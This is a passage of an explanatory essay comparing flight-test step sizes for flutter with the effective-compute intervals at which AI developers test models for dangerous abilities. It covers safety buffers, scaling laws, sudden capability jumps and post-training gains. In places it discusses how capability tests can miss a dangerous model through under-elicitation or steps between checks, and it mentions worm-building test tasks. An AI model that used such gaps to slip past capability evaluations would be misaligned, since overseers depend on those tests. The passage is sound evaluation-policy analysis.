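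The step therefore has to be small compared with the range of speeds over which declining damping gives warning. A 27-knot step is only 8% of 350 knots, but it covers a quarter of that range. Some test points may also yield no usable measurement. Engineers got damping estimates at only 15 of the test wing's 21 points, because the shaker often failed to excite the bending vibration enough.

### The flutter margin

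Damping may give no warning at all until two frequencies have almost merged. In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a measure, the flutter margin, that uses the frequencies as well. Let *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ be the frequencies of the two vibrations, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ the rates at which they die away, in matching units. The flutter margin *F* is:

*F* = [(*ω*₂² − *ω*₁²)/2 + (*β*₂² − *β*₁²)/2]² + 4*β*₁*β*₂[(*ω*₂² + *ω*₁²)/2 + 2((*β*₁ + *β*₂)/2)²] − [((*β*₂ − *β*₁)/(*β*₂ + *β*₁)) × (*ω*₂² − *ω*₁²)/2 + 2((*β*₁ + *β*₂)/2)²]²

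*F* is positive while the aircraft is stable and reaches zero when either vibration stops dying away. If both die away slowly and at the same rate, the formula reduces to nearly this:

*F* ≈ [(*ω*₂² − *ω*₁²)/2]²

The margin then shrinks as the frequencies approach each other, even if the damping stays the same. Suppose a crew testing an imaginary aircraft finds equal, unchanging damping in both vibrations at three speeds, all at the same Mach number:

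| Equivalent airspeed | Lower frequency | Higher frequency | Flutter margin *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 12.0 Hz | 20.0 Hz | 16,384 |
| 350 knots | 12.7 Hz | 19.7 Hz | 12,860 |
| 400 knots | 13.6 Hz | 19.2 Hz | 8,435 |

If an engineer plots *F* against dynamic pressure, a straight line through the points reaches zero at about 484 knots, even though the damping alone shows no sign of flutter.

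The line also gives a reason to shorten the steps even before damping changes. If *F* falls in proportion to the rise in dynamic pressure, a 50-knot step from 400 knots uses up about 30% more of the margin than one from 300 knots.

However, a small measurement error can change the prediction a lot. In theory, *F* follows a quadratic curve, which Lind used for the test wing. A quadratic through the three points above reaches zero at 473 knots. If the engineers had measured 19.6 Hz instead of 19.7 Hz at the middle speed, it would reach zero at 528 knots, while the straight-line prediction would hardly change.

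With a 15% margin, the crew could go to 412 knots based on the first curve and 459 based on the second. An error of 0.1 Hz could therefore turn a justified step of 12 knots into one of nearly 60. Three measurements are just enough to define a quadratic, so none is left to reveal an error. A fourth test point would be a better basis for the next step than a more elaborate curve.

### The flutterometer

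NASA's flutterometer combines flight measurements with a theoretical model of the aircraft. At each test point, analysts compare how the aircraft responds to shaking with the model's prediction, and widen the model's range of uncertainty until it covers the difference. They calculate the lowest speed at which any version of the model within that range would flutter. A crew can choose a step that stays below this speed, even at low speeds where damping shows no useful trend.

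Lind compared the methods on the test wing. The table gives the error in each method's predicted flutter speed, based on the test points at one Mach number. A plus sign means the method overestimated the flutter speed, which is the dangerous kind of error.

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Flutter margin | Flutterometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.6% | no valid answer | −1.2% |
| 0.60 | −6.8% | no valid answer | −1.1% |
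| 0.65 | no valid answer | no valid answer | −1.1% |
| 0.70 | −1.4% | no valid answer | −1.1% |
| 0.75 | no valid answer | +1.3% | −1.3% |
| 0.80 | +1.3% | −0.1% | −2.2% |

The flutterometer was the only one of the three that always produced an estimate, and its estimates were always slightly cautious. But the wing actually fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the "true" speeds at lower Mach numbers come from a model and assumptions about the wing's behavior. The flutterometer's close agreement with those speeds may partly reflect the use of similar theory in both calculations.

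Near Mach 0.8, all three prediction errors were small compared with a 15% margin. The flutter-margin method was almost exactly right, while the flutterometer's predictions stayed conservative and did not become more accurate as the wing approached flutter. Lind suggests using the flutterometer to choose the early steps and relying more on the measured trends at high speed, still with extreme caution.

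### When damping collapses within one step

The imaginary aircraft also shows how suddenly flutter can begin. Suppose its damping is about 0.04. In this simple model, both vibrations keep all of that damping until their frequencies meet at about 484 knots, and then one loses it completely within about one more knot. A crew stepping from 470 to 490 knots would measure undiminished damping at 470 and encounter flutter before reaching 490. Even with 5-knot steps, the damping measurements would probably give no warning.

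Real aircraft often lose damping more gradually, as the KC-135 did. But in 1995 Kehoe doubted that the usual techniques could predict a sudden drop between test points early enough. He considered the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of the test. Engineers do not calculate damping during this acceleration and must judge the live sensor traces by intuition and experience.

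Smaller steps may not help, so testers need other protection. Norton advises tracking both of the vibrations that could combine, because typically only one rapidly loses damping, and that one may be harder to see in the data. Before the first flight, engineers can also test a scale model in a wind tunnel beyond the aircraft's normal speeds, sometimes letting it flutter. The 15% margin keeps the crew away from flutter, provided the predicted flutter speed is roughly right.

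Kehoe wanted computers to estimate stability continuously during the flight and show the measurements beside the predictions. Engineers could then monitor the aircraft throughout the acceleration without stopping at fixed test points. The size of the planned step would matter less than how quickly the computer could detect a change and the pilot could respond.

Crews also prepare in case the warning fails. Norton recommends a direct radio link between the engineer watching the vibrations and the pilot, so that nobody has to relay an order to stop. On that order, the pilot cuts engine power and may raise the nose slightly to lose speed. Air brakes can help, but on some aircraft they make flutter worse.

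Slowing to just below the speed at which the shaking began may not stop it. A gust or a control movement may have set off the flutter when the aircraft was already well above the lowest speed at which flutter can occur. The pilot may therefore have to slow down by more than the last step.

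## AI developers' intervals in multiples of effective compute

A flight crew can read airspeed from an instrument, but AI developers have to construct the scale on which they measure a step. When AI companies first set rules for how often to test their models for dangerous abilities, in 2023 and 2024, most of them measured the interval in effective compute. This measure starts with the simplest scale, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and adjusts it for better algorithms, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. Later versions of the companies' policies changed these rules, but the early versions show most clearly how AI developers chose a step ratio.

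### Estimating effective compute

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by an efficiency factor, which is how many times more computation an older method would need to produce an equally good model. If a developer trains a new model with twice the computation of its last one, using a method that is twice as efficient, the step ratio is 2 in raw computation but 2 × 2 = 4 in effective compute.

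A developer can't measure the efficiency factor directly and has to infer it from results. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, planned to do this by tracking how capabilities improve with scale, for example through a model's loss on a test set. One way to make the estimate is:

1. Researchers train several models with an older, fixed method, using a different amount of computation for each, and measure their losses.
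2. They fit a curve that gives the expected loss for any amount of computation.
3. They measure the new model's loss and use the curve to find how much computation the old method would have needed to reach it. That amount is the new model's effective compute.
4. They divide it by the computation they actually used, which gives the efficiency factor.

For an invented example, let *C* be computation as a multiple of what the last model used, and suppose the curve for the old method is:

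*L* = 1.5 + 0.5 / *C*^0.15

The last model had a loss of 2.000. The old method would reach a loss of 1.951 with twice the computation and 1.906 with four times. The developer trains the new model with twice the computation and measures a loss of 1.906. The new model's effective compute is therefore four times that of the last model, and the efficiency factor is 4 / 2 = 2.

An error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change the estimated step ratio from 4 to 3.4 or 4.7, because the curve is so flat. The developer has also probably never trained a model with the old method and four times the computation, so this part of the curve is an extrapolation, like a flight engineer's line through damping measurements.

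In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic estimated that the computation used for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms had the effect of another 2.8-fold a year. Together these increased effective compute about 12-fold a year. Anthropic also informally estimated 3-fold a year for post-training enhancements, which are gains from fine-tuning, tools or better prompting after the main training. This brought the total to about 35-fold a year. A scale based on the loss after the main training does not include the gains from post-training enhancements.

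### The rules as first written

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to test their models for severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three of them had already published detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set an interval in effective compute. The South Korean internet company NAVER published a similar rule in June 2024.

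| Developer | First published | Test after a rise of | Tests during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times in effective compute | Required |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | More than 2 times in effective compute | Required |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times in effective compute | Not stated |
| NAVER | June 2024 | 6 times in "performance" | Not stated |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NAVER combined their multiples of effective compute with a three-month limit. With perfect tests and no further margin, a twofold interval would typically overshoot to 1.4 times the dangerous level, a fourfold interval to 2 times and a sixfold interval to 2.4 times. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, these intervals would last about three, seven and nine months.

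Some policies were worded more firmly than others. Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold jump, "including if this occurs mid-training". In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. The cases in which this would apply included the twofold rise and a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Effective compute already accounts for better algorithms, so the second condition would matter mainly for a breakthrough whose effect OpenAI had not yet measured.

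The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company only as "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. NAVER (2024) planned to test its most advanced systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold, but did not define a sixfold rise. A test score that goes from 10% to 60% has arguably risen sixfold, but a score that starts at 20% can never do so because it can't exceed 100%. NAVER suggested using training compute as an indicator, which would make its rule resemble Google DeepMind's.

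Whether a developer tests during training can matter more than the multiple it chooses. Suppose a company trains a new model with 20 times the effective compute of its last one. Under a fourfold rule that applies during training, staff would test the model at 4 times the old level, at 16 times and at the end. If they tested only finished models, the step between tests would be 20 times, whatever interval the policy set.

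However, a partly trained model is harder to test. Anthropic warned that such a model may perform poorly because it has not yet had fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model useful, and that performance may not rise steadily with computation during training. Staff would therefore do some fine-tuning before each mid-training test, and the company thought it might need to do the full fine-tuning at higher levels of risk.

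### The safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at a level below the dangerous one. It aimed for the gap between the two levels, which it called a safety buffer, to be a factor of six in effective compute.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test, at four times that level, comes at 396 units and gives the warning. Effective compute can then still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (6 / 4) before it reaches 600. With the same warning level and only a threefold buffer, the dangerous level would have been 300, and the test at 396 would have come too late.

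Anthropic wanted the remaining factor of 1.5 so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests. Unlike the 25% plateau of a new reactor, the fourfold mark was therefore not a hold point. Training would stop only if a test gave a warning and the stronger safeguards were not ready.

The time allowed by the factor of 1.5 depends on the training run. If effective compute grows at a constant pace and the model reaches the test point after 60 days, it reaches the dangerous level about 30 days later. A run that reaches the test point in 20 days leaves only about 10 days. Anthropic had written that serious tests might be very time-consuming, and in 2025 it said that testing a model and deciding what to do should ideally take no more than about a month.

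Post-training enhancements also use up part of the buffer. Anthropic informally estimates that they multiply effective compute by 3 each year, which is a factor of 1.3 over three months. The largest step between tests would then be about 5.3 times instead of 4, leaving only a factor of 1.1 in the buffer. Over six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, enhancements would add a factor of 1.7 and the largest step would be 6.9 times, more than the whole buffer.

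Google DeepMind made its buffer the same size as its interval, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It planned tests that it was confident a model would trigger before coming within that distance of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just below the warning level at one test would be just below the dangerous level at the next. Google DeepMind would still get a warning before the model reached the dangerous level, but it would have almost no time to run the tests unless the actual buffer was larger than the sixfold minimum.

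### What the buffer assumed about tests

To place a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, a developer has to know how a model with that much compute would do on the test. Anthropic was far from knowing this when it wrote its first tests of autonomy. The policy lists five placeholder tasks, each taking a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the "conservative" 50% mark to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting 50% with a factor of six.

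The test could also miss a model that should trigger the warning. Anthropic counted one success in ten tries as a pass because it expected that developers could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. But a model with that success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten tries. If its success rate were 10% on all five tasks, it would have only about a 77% chance of passing the three needed to trigger the warning.

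Another assumption is that testers get the best out of the model. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, points out that a test shows an example of what a model can do, not an upper limit. It cites a finding that a model did better when the user offered it a $300,000 tip. If an attacker could bring out more of a model's ability than testers do, the true gap between the warning and the danger is less than sixfold.

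In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the size of a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic dropped the figure from the new version of the policy, under which staff would instead estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's test results.

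Dropping a number that nobody could verify was more honest than keeping it, but it removed the only published link between the interval and the dangerous level. A fourfold interval keeps a model below that level if there is a verified sixfold buffer, but without a buffer of known size, a model could reach nearly four times the level before anyone noticed.

### What would happen after a warning

Version 1.0 set out the retreat in some detail. If the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate them and go on training. If they were not, it would pause and analyse the model, and what followed depended on the result:

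- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company would then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.
- If the test had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than six times, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed.

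If nobody has copied a model's weights, a developer who deletes them can back out more completely than a cancer doctor or a test pilot can, but deletion does not undo anything the model has already done.

The provision for overcautious tests was reasonable when the tests were new, and the board of directors had to approve any change. But the provision let people who already had an unwelcome result decide how much it should count. Otto Maynard had raised the same concern at the Susquehanna hearing.

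### Reasons for an interval, and for its size

The developers and their advisers gave good reasons for testing AI models at intervals. Anthropic wrote that developers can't easily avoid ever training a model past a threshold, because they train models in discrete sizes and testing them partway takes effort. Regular tests limit how far past the threshold a model can go. OpenAI added that some safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to build, so it needed forecasts and early warnings. Google DeepMind wanted each round of tests to show whether a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round.

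METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its policy and contributed expertise to Google DeepMind's. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that such a policy should reliably indicate how likely a developer is to notice when further scaling has become too dangerous. That is a reason to test regularly, but it would support a twofold interval as much as a sixfold one.

The British government's 2023 guidance recommends monitoring AI systems during development and after release. Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) chose this as one of eight recommendations they considered essential. They reasoned that someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and that new risks can appear later, when users fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. None of the eight sets a multiple of effective compute.

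Anderson-Samways and colleagues described Anthropic's monitoring during training as fairly strong and did not discuss whether four was the right multiple. They were more critical of the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for misuse was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe, and they objected that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. They suggested borrowing limits from other industries, where the highest tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Their objection also applies to the interval, because a developer cannot work out how far a step might overshoot a threshold without knowing where the threshold is.

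Reasons for the size of the interval are almost entirely missing. The policies contain only these:

| Figure | Explanation in the policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's buffer of 6 | It must exceed the interval of 4, so that training can continue during tests |
| Anthropic's possible later interval of 2 | Greater risk may call for more frequent tests |
| Anthropic's interval of 4 | None |
| OpenAI's interval of 2 | None, beyond the aim of catching any non-trivial change |
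| Google DeepMind's interval of 6 | None, but a conversion into model size |
| NAVER's interval of 6 | None |

The explanation for Anthropic's buffer takes the interval as given. An interval of 10 with a buffer of 15 would have the same ratio of 1.5, so the ratio can't justify either figure. The possible change to a twofold interval shows that Anthropic thought steps should shrink as the stakes rise, but the company did not work out why they should start at fourfold.

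OpenAI's aim comes closest to a reason for the size of the interval. If a twofold rise in effective compute were the smallest that produced a detectable change in capability, it would be a sensible lower limit on the interval, like the 40% dose step of Simon and colleagues. However, OpenAI published no evidence that a twofold rise is the smallest that does so.

Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. If a developer enlarges the model and its training data in the same proportion, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a sixfold rise makes the model about 2.4 times as large. By the same rule, a fourfold rise corresponds to a model twice as large. The developers may have chosen steps that matched a typical jump from one model to the next. Such steps would be convenient, but they would not be based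 on how quickly danger grows. NAVER may have taken its sixfold figure from Google DeepMind, which had published it a month earlier.

A shorter interval may suit a developer with weaker tests or a smaller buffer, so the three multiples may be consistent. But no developer compared its multiple with the others, and apart from Anthropic's remark about higher risk, none said what would make it change the number. By contrast, laboratories that follow the OECD's rat test can calculate a new step ratio as soon as they have a better estimate of how steeply deaths rise with dose.

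### How the meaning of "fourfold" changed

Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Under version 1.0, a fourfold rise in effective compute meant that a round of tests was due, but in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it is one of the results used to decide whether a full round is necessary.

Staff first did a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A model qualified if its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of other improvements had built up. Otherwise it needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

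The measure had also changed. The 2023 policy gave loss on a test set as an example. In version 2.1, a model has *K* times the effective compute of a baseline model if, after its main training, it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with *K* times the training computation. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training, using a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

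The choice of tasks and weights can decide whether a model gets a full assessment. Suppose a model has improved on science as much as it would with three times the computation, and on coding as much as it would with six times. If the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, the result is the square root of 18, or about 4.2, and the model qualifies. With two-thirds of the weight on science, the result is about 3.8, and the developer doesn't have to test the model further. The newer measure is still better for safety purposes, because general text prediction can improve without much change in the abilities that worry the developer, or vice versa.

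Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one also stops small steps from adding up unnoticed. If each of four successive models has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, they reach 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times the level of the last assessment, and the fourth passes the threshold of 4 and qualifies for a full assessment. But if staff check only finished models, the actual interval between assessments is 5.1. Tracking effective compute during training would show earlier that a model had passed the threshold, and Anthropic wanted to finish the tests and decide within about a month of that point.

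Version 2.1 allowed smaller steps in two situations. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another of equal or greater capability, so the permitted step ratio was 1. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready. Norton gives flight testers similar advice, but they can use a predicted flutter speed and a damping curve to decide when to shorten a step. Anthropic left one person to judge whether to shorten a step and by how much, and version 2.2, issued six weeks later, did not change the rule.

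## How much capability one compute step can add

Whether a step ratio of 4 is small depends on how much more a model can do after its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) rises fourfold. Researchers can estimate this reasonably well for a model's average ability, but much less well for any single ability, such as writing a computer worm. Developers can also improve a model more than a fourfold step typically would while adding very little training computation.

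### The average gain from a fourfold rise

Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to existing models to predict the loss of a larger one. Loss averages the errors in a huge number of guesses about text, so it falls smoothly as computation grows. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Kaplan notes that researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

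But it is hard to translate a fall in loss into what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful scale, which combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the same approach for its capability index.

To find out what computation adds, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family share one training method, so the differences between them come mainly from computation. Within a family, capability *C* rises with the logarithm of the training computation *F*:

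*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Better algorithms raise *b*. Multiplying the computation by *r* adds *k* ln *r* to the capability score. The average *k* was 0.168, so a fourfold increase in computation adds 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23. That is slightly more than the gap between two leading models released 15 months apart, GPT-4 (March 2023), which scores 1.60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), which scores 1.81.

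Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit of *C* corresponds to about 24 index points. The next table converts the three intervals that AI developers chose. It gives ranges because *k* varies from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families.

| Rise in computation | Gain in index points | Range | Length of task a model can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 1.5 times as long |
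| 4 times | 5.5 | 4.0 to 6.6 | 2.4 times as long |
| 6 times | 7.2 | 5.1 to 8.5 | 3.0 times as long |

The last column uses a link that Ho and colleagues found between capability scores and METR's time horizon. The horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time.

These conversions are rough because the LLaMA models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers now train models differently. Still, they suggest that a twofold step is close to the smallest the index can detect. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, about 3 points either side of its score. This gives some support to steps larger than twofold, but it does not show that a fourfold step is safe.

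### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. In simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. If a dangerous ability develops like this, testers could find no sign of it at one check and a model that has it at the next.

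Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring causes most of these jumps. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in the large set of benchmarks they examined occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually when they scored each answer by how far it was from the right one.

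An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model has to get every step right, and each rise in computation halves its error rate per step:

| | Start | After 1 rise | After 2 rises | After 3 rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a single step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Success at the whole task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% |

A tester who scores only whole tasks sees success go from 1% to 36% in two increases. Scoring each step within the tasks would have shown steady progress, and the tester could have used it to forecast the change in whole-task success.

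Completing the whole task usually matters more for safety, because an attacker gains little from a worm that fails at its last step. The argument about scoring therefore does not make a fourfold step in compute any smaller. If the argument is right, though, testers could get an earlier warning by measuring partial progress, just as flight engineers can watch two frequencies approach each other while damping still looks normal. The testers would need to know which steps the dangerous task requires.

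Forecasts of particular abilities have a mixed record. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on another task, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

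Ho and colleagues had more success with benchmarks that many models had already taken. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the curve explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. A single capability number does not fully capture how a model performs on different tasks. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken.

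On this curve, the gain from a given step depends on the model's starting score. If *α* is 5, a fourfold increase in compute raises a score from 1% to 3%, from 10% to 26%, or from 50% to 76%. Ho and colleagues warn that estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models still score close to zero, but developers most need a forecast at that stage, just before scores begin to climb.

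### Gains from very little extra training

Soon after Anthropic chose its fourfold interval, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed post-training enhancements, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser. For each enhancement, the paper estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without it.

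One example was Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The table gives some of the survey's other results.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each answer |
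|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent program that plans, tests and revises code | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the model to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

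Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many gains were also narrow. For example, Toolformer barely improved at translation, and step-by-step prompting helped newer models less.

Narrow gains are still a serious problem for a compute interval, because the abilities that worry developers are also narrow. Anthropic's informal estimate that enhancements multiply effective compute by 3 each year may be right on average, but a single new tool that improved a model's hacking as much as a twentyfold rise in computation would use up all of Anthropic's original sixfold safety buffer without any new training run. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer to allow for future enhancements.

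The largest change since then has been reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates its value by comparing OpenAI's o1 with its probable predecessor, GPT-4o. The researchers fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining computation for earlier OpenAI models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on a test of advanced science questions.

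Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Yet reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation, a step ratio below 1.2. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. For Anthropic's models, about half the gain seemed to come from the training and half from longer thinking when the model answers. The estimates rest on little data and on guesses about which models share a base model.

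Data that Kaplan published in December 2026 suggest the same. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A developer who estimated effective compute from pretraining loss would have calculated a step ratio of about 1 between GPT-4o and o3, and considered GPT-4.5 the larger step.

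The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is four times what a fourfold increase in computation typically adds. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper bound.

Newer results for tools are harder to convert into an equivalent increase in training computation. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on a test of expert knowledge in 100 fields, more than 3 percentage points above its score without them. How much extra training computation would produce the same gain depends on how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A developer could make the comparison for its own models by running each dangerous-capability test with and without tools, then comparing the difference with the gain from a larger training run.

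A compute interval can limit only the progress a model makes from training at larger scale. Anthropic's separate six-month trigger for a full assessment helps catch progress from other sources, but in well under six months, reasoning training could add more capability than a fourfold increase in compute would.

### How long an interval lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a step ratio of *r* lasts this many months:

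*T* = 12 × ln *r* / ln *G*

In an example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one. Effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, and any given increase would take half as long.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scores, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Dividing by *k* gives 3.27, which corresponds to an estimated 26-fold annual growth in effective compute. Better algorithms contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 units, equivalent to a sixfold gain in efficiency, and the rest corresponds to 4.5-fold growth in computation.

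Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024. By the same conversion, effective compute grew about 33-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (Anthropic's illustration) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 26-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5 months | 5.1 months | 6.6 months |
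| 33-fold (reasoning models) | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 6.1 months |
| 81-fold (double the progress of the first row) | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of anywhere from 1 to 50 each year. If computation also grows 4.5-fold a year, a fourfold step in the two combined could last from 3 to 11 months.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress are just as far apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three, ranging from about 3× to 4× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. It may overstate progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up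 can learn from those ahead of them.

A single factor may also be too simple. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes algorithms that help models of every size from those that help mainly large ones. If many important advances help mainly large models, measuring efficiency on small models will understate the size of the step to a large one.

Outsiders have also misjudged how much computation developers use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If computation grew more slowly than outsiders thought, algorithms must have improved faster to produce the same models. The totals in the table would not change, because they come from capability scores and *k*, not from estimates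 of the leading models' computation.

The rate may now be higher than any in the table, at least at one company. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

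If effective compute had been growing 33-fold a year and the pace of progress then doubled, effective compute would grow fourfold in about 2.4 months and twofold in about five weeks. If tests were required at every twofold increase, staff who met Anthropic's target of about a month per round would barely finish one round before the next was due.

### Uneven steps since 2024

A yearly average doesn't show how much progress can vary from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well,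 so the exact rate is uncertain.

Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year on the capability index, compared with 14 for reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no external tools, and developers had not focused on training for such conditions. Only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and use for reinforcement learning. Progress may have been slower in areas where answers are harder to check. Many hacking tasks are easy to check automatically, so they could well follow the faster trend.

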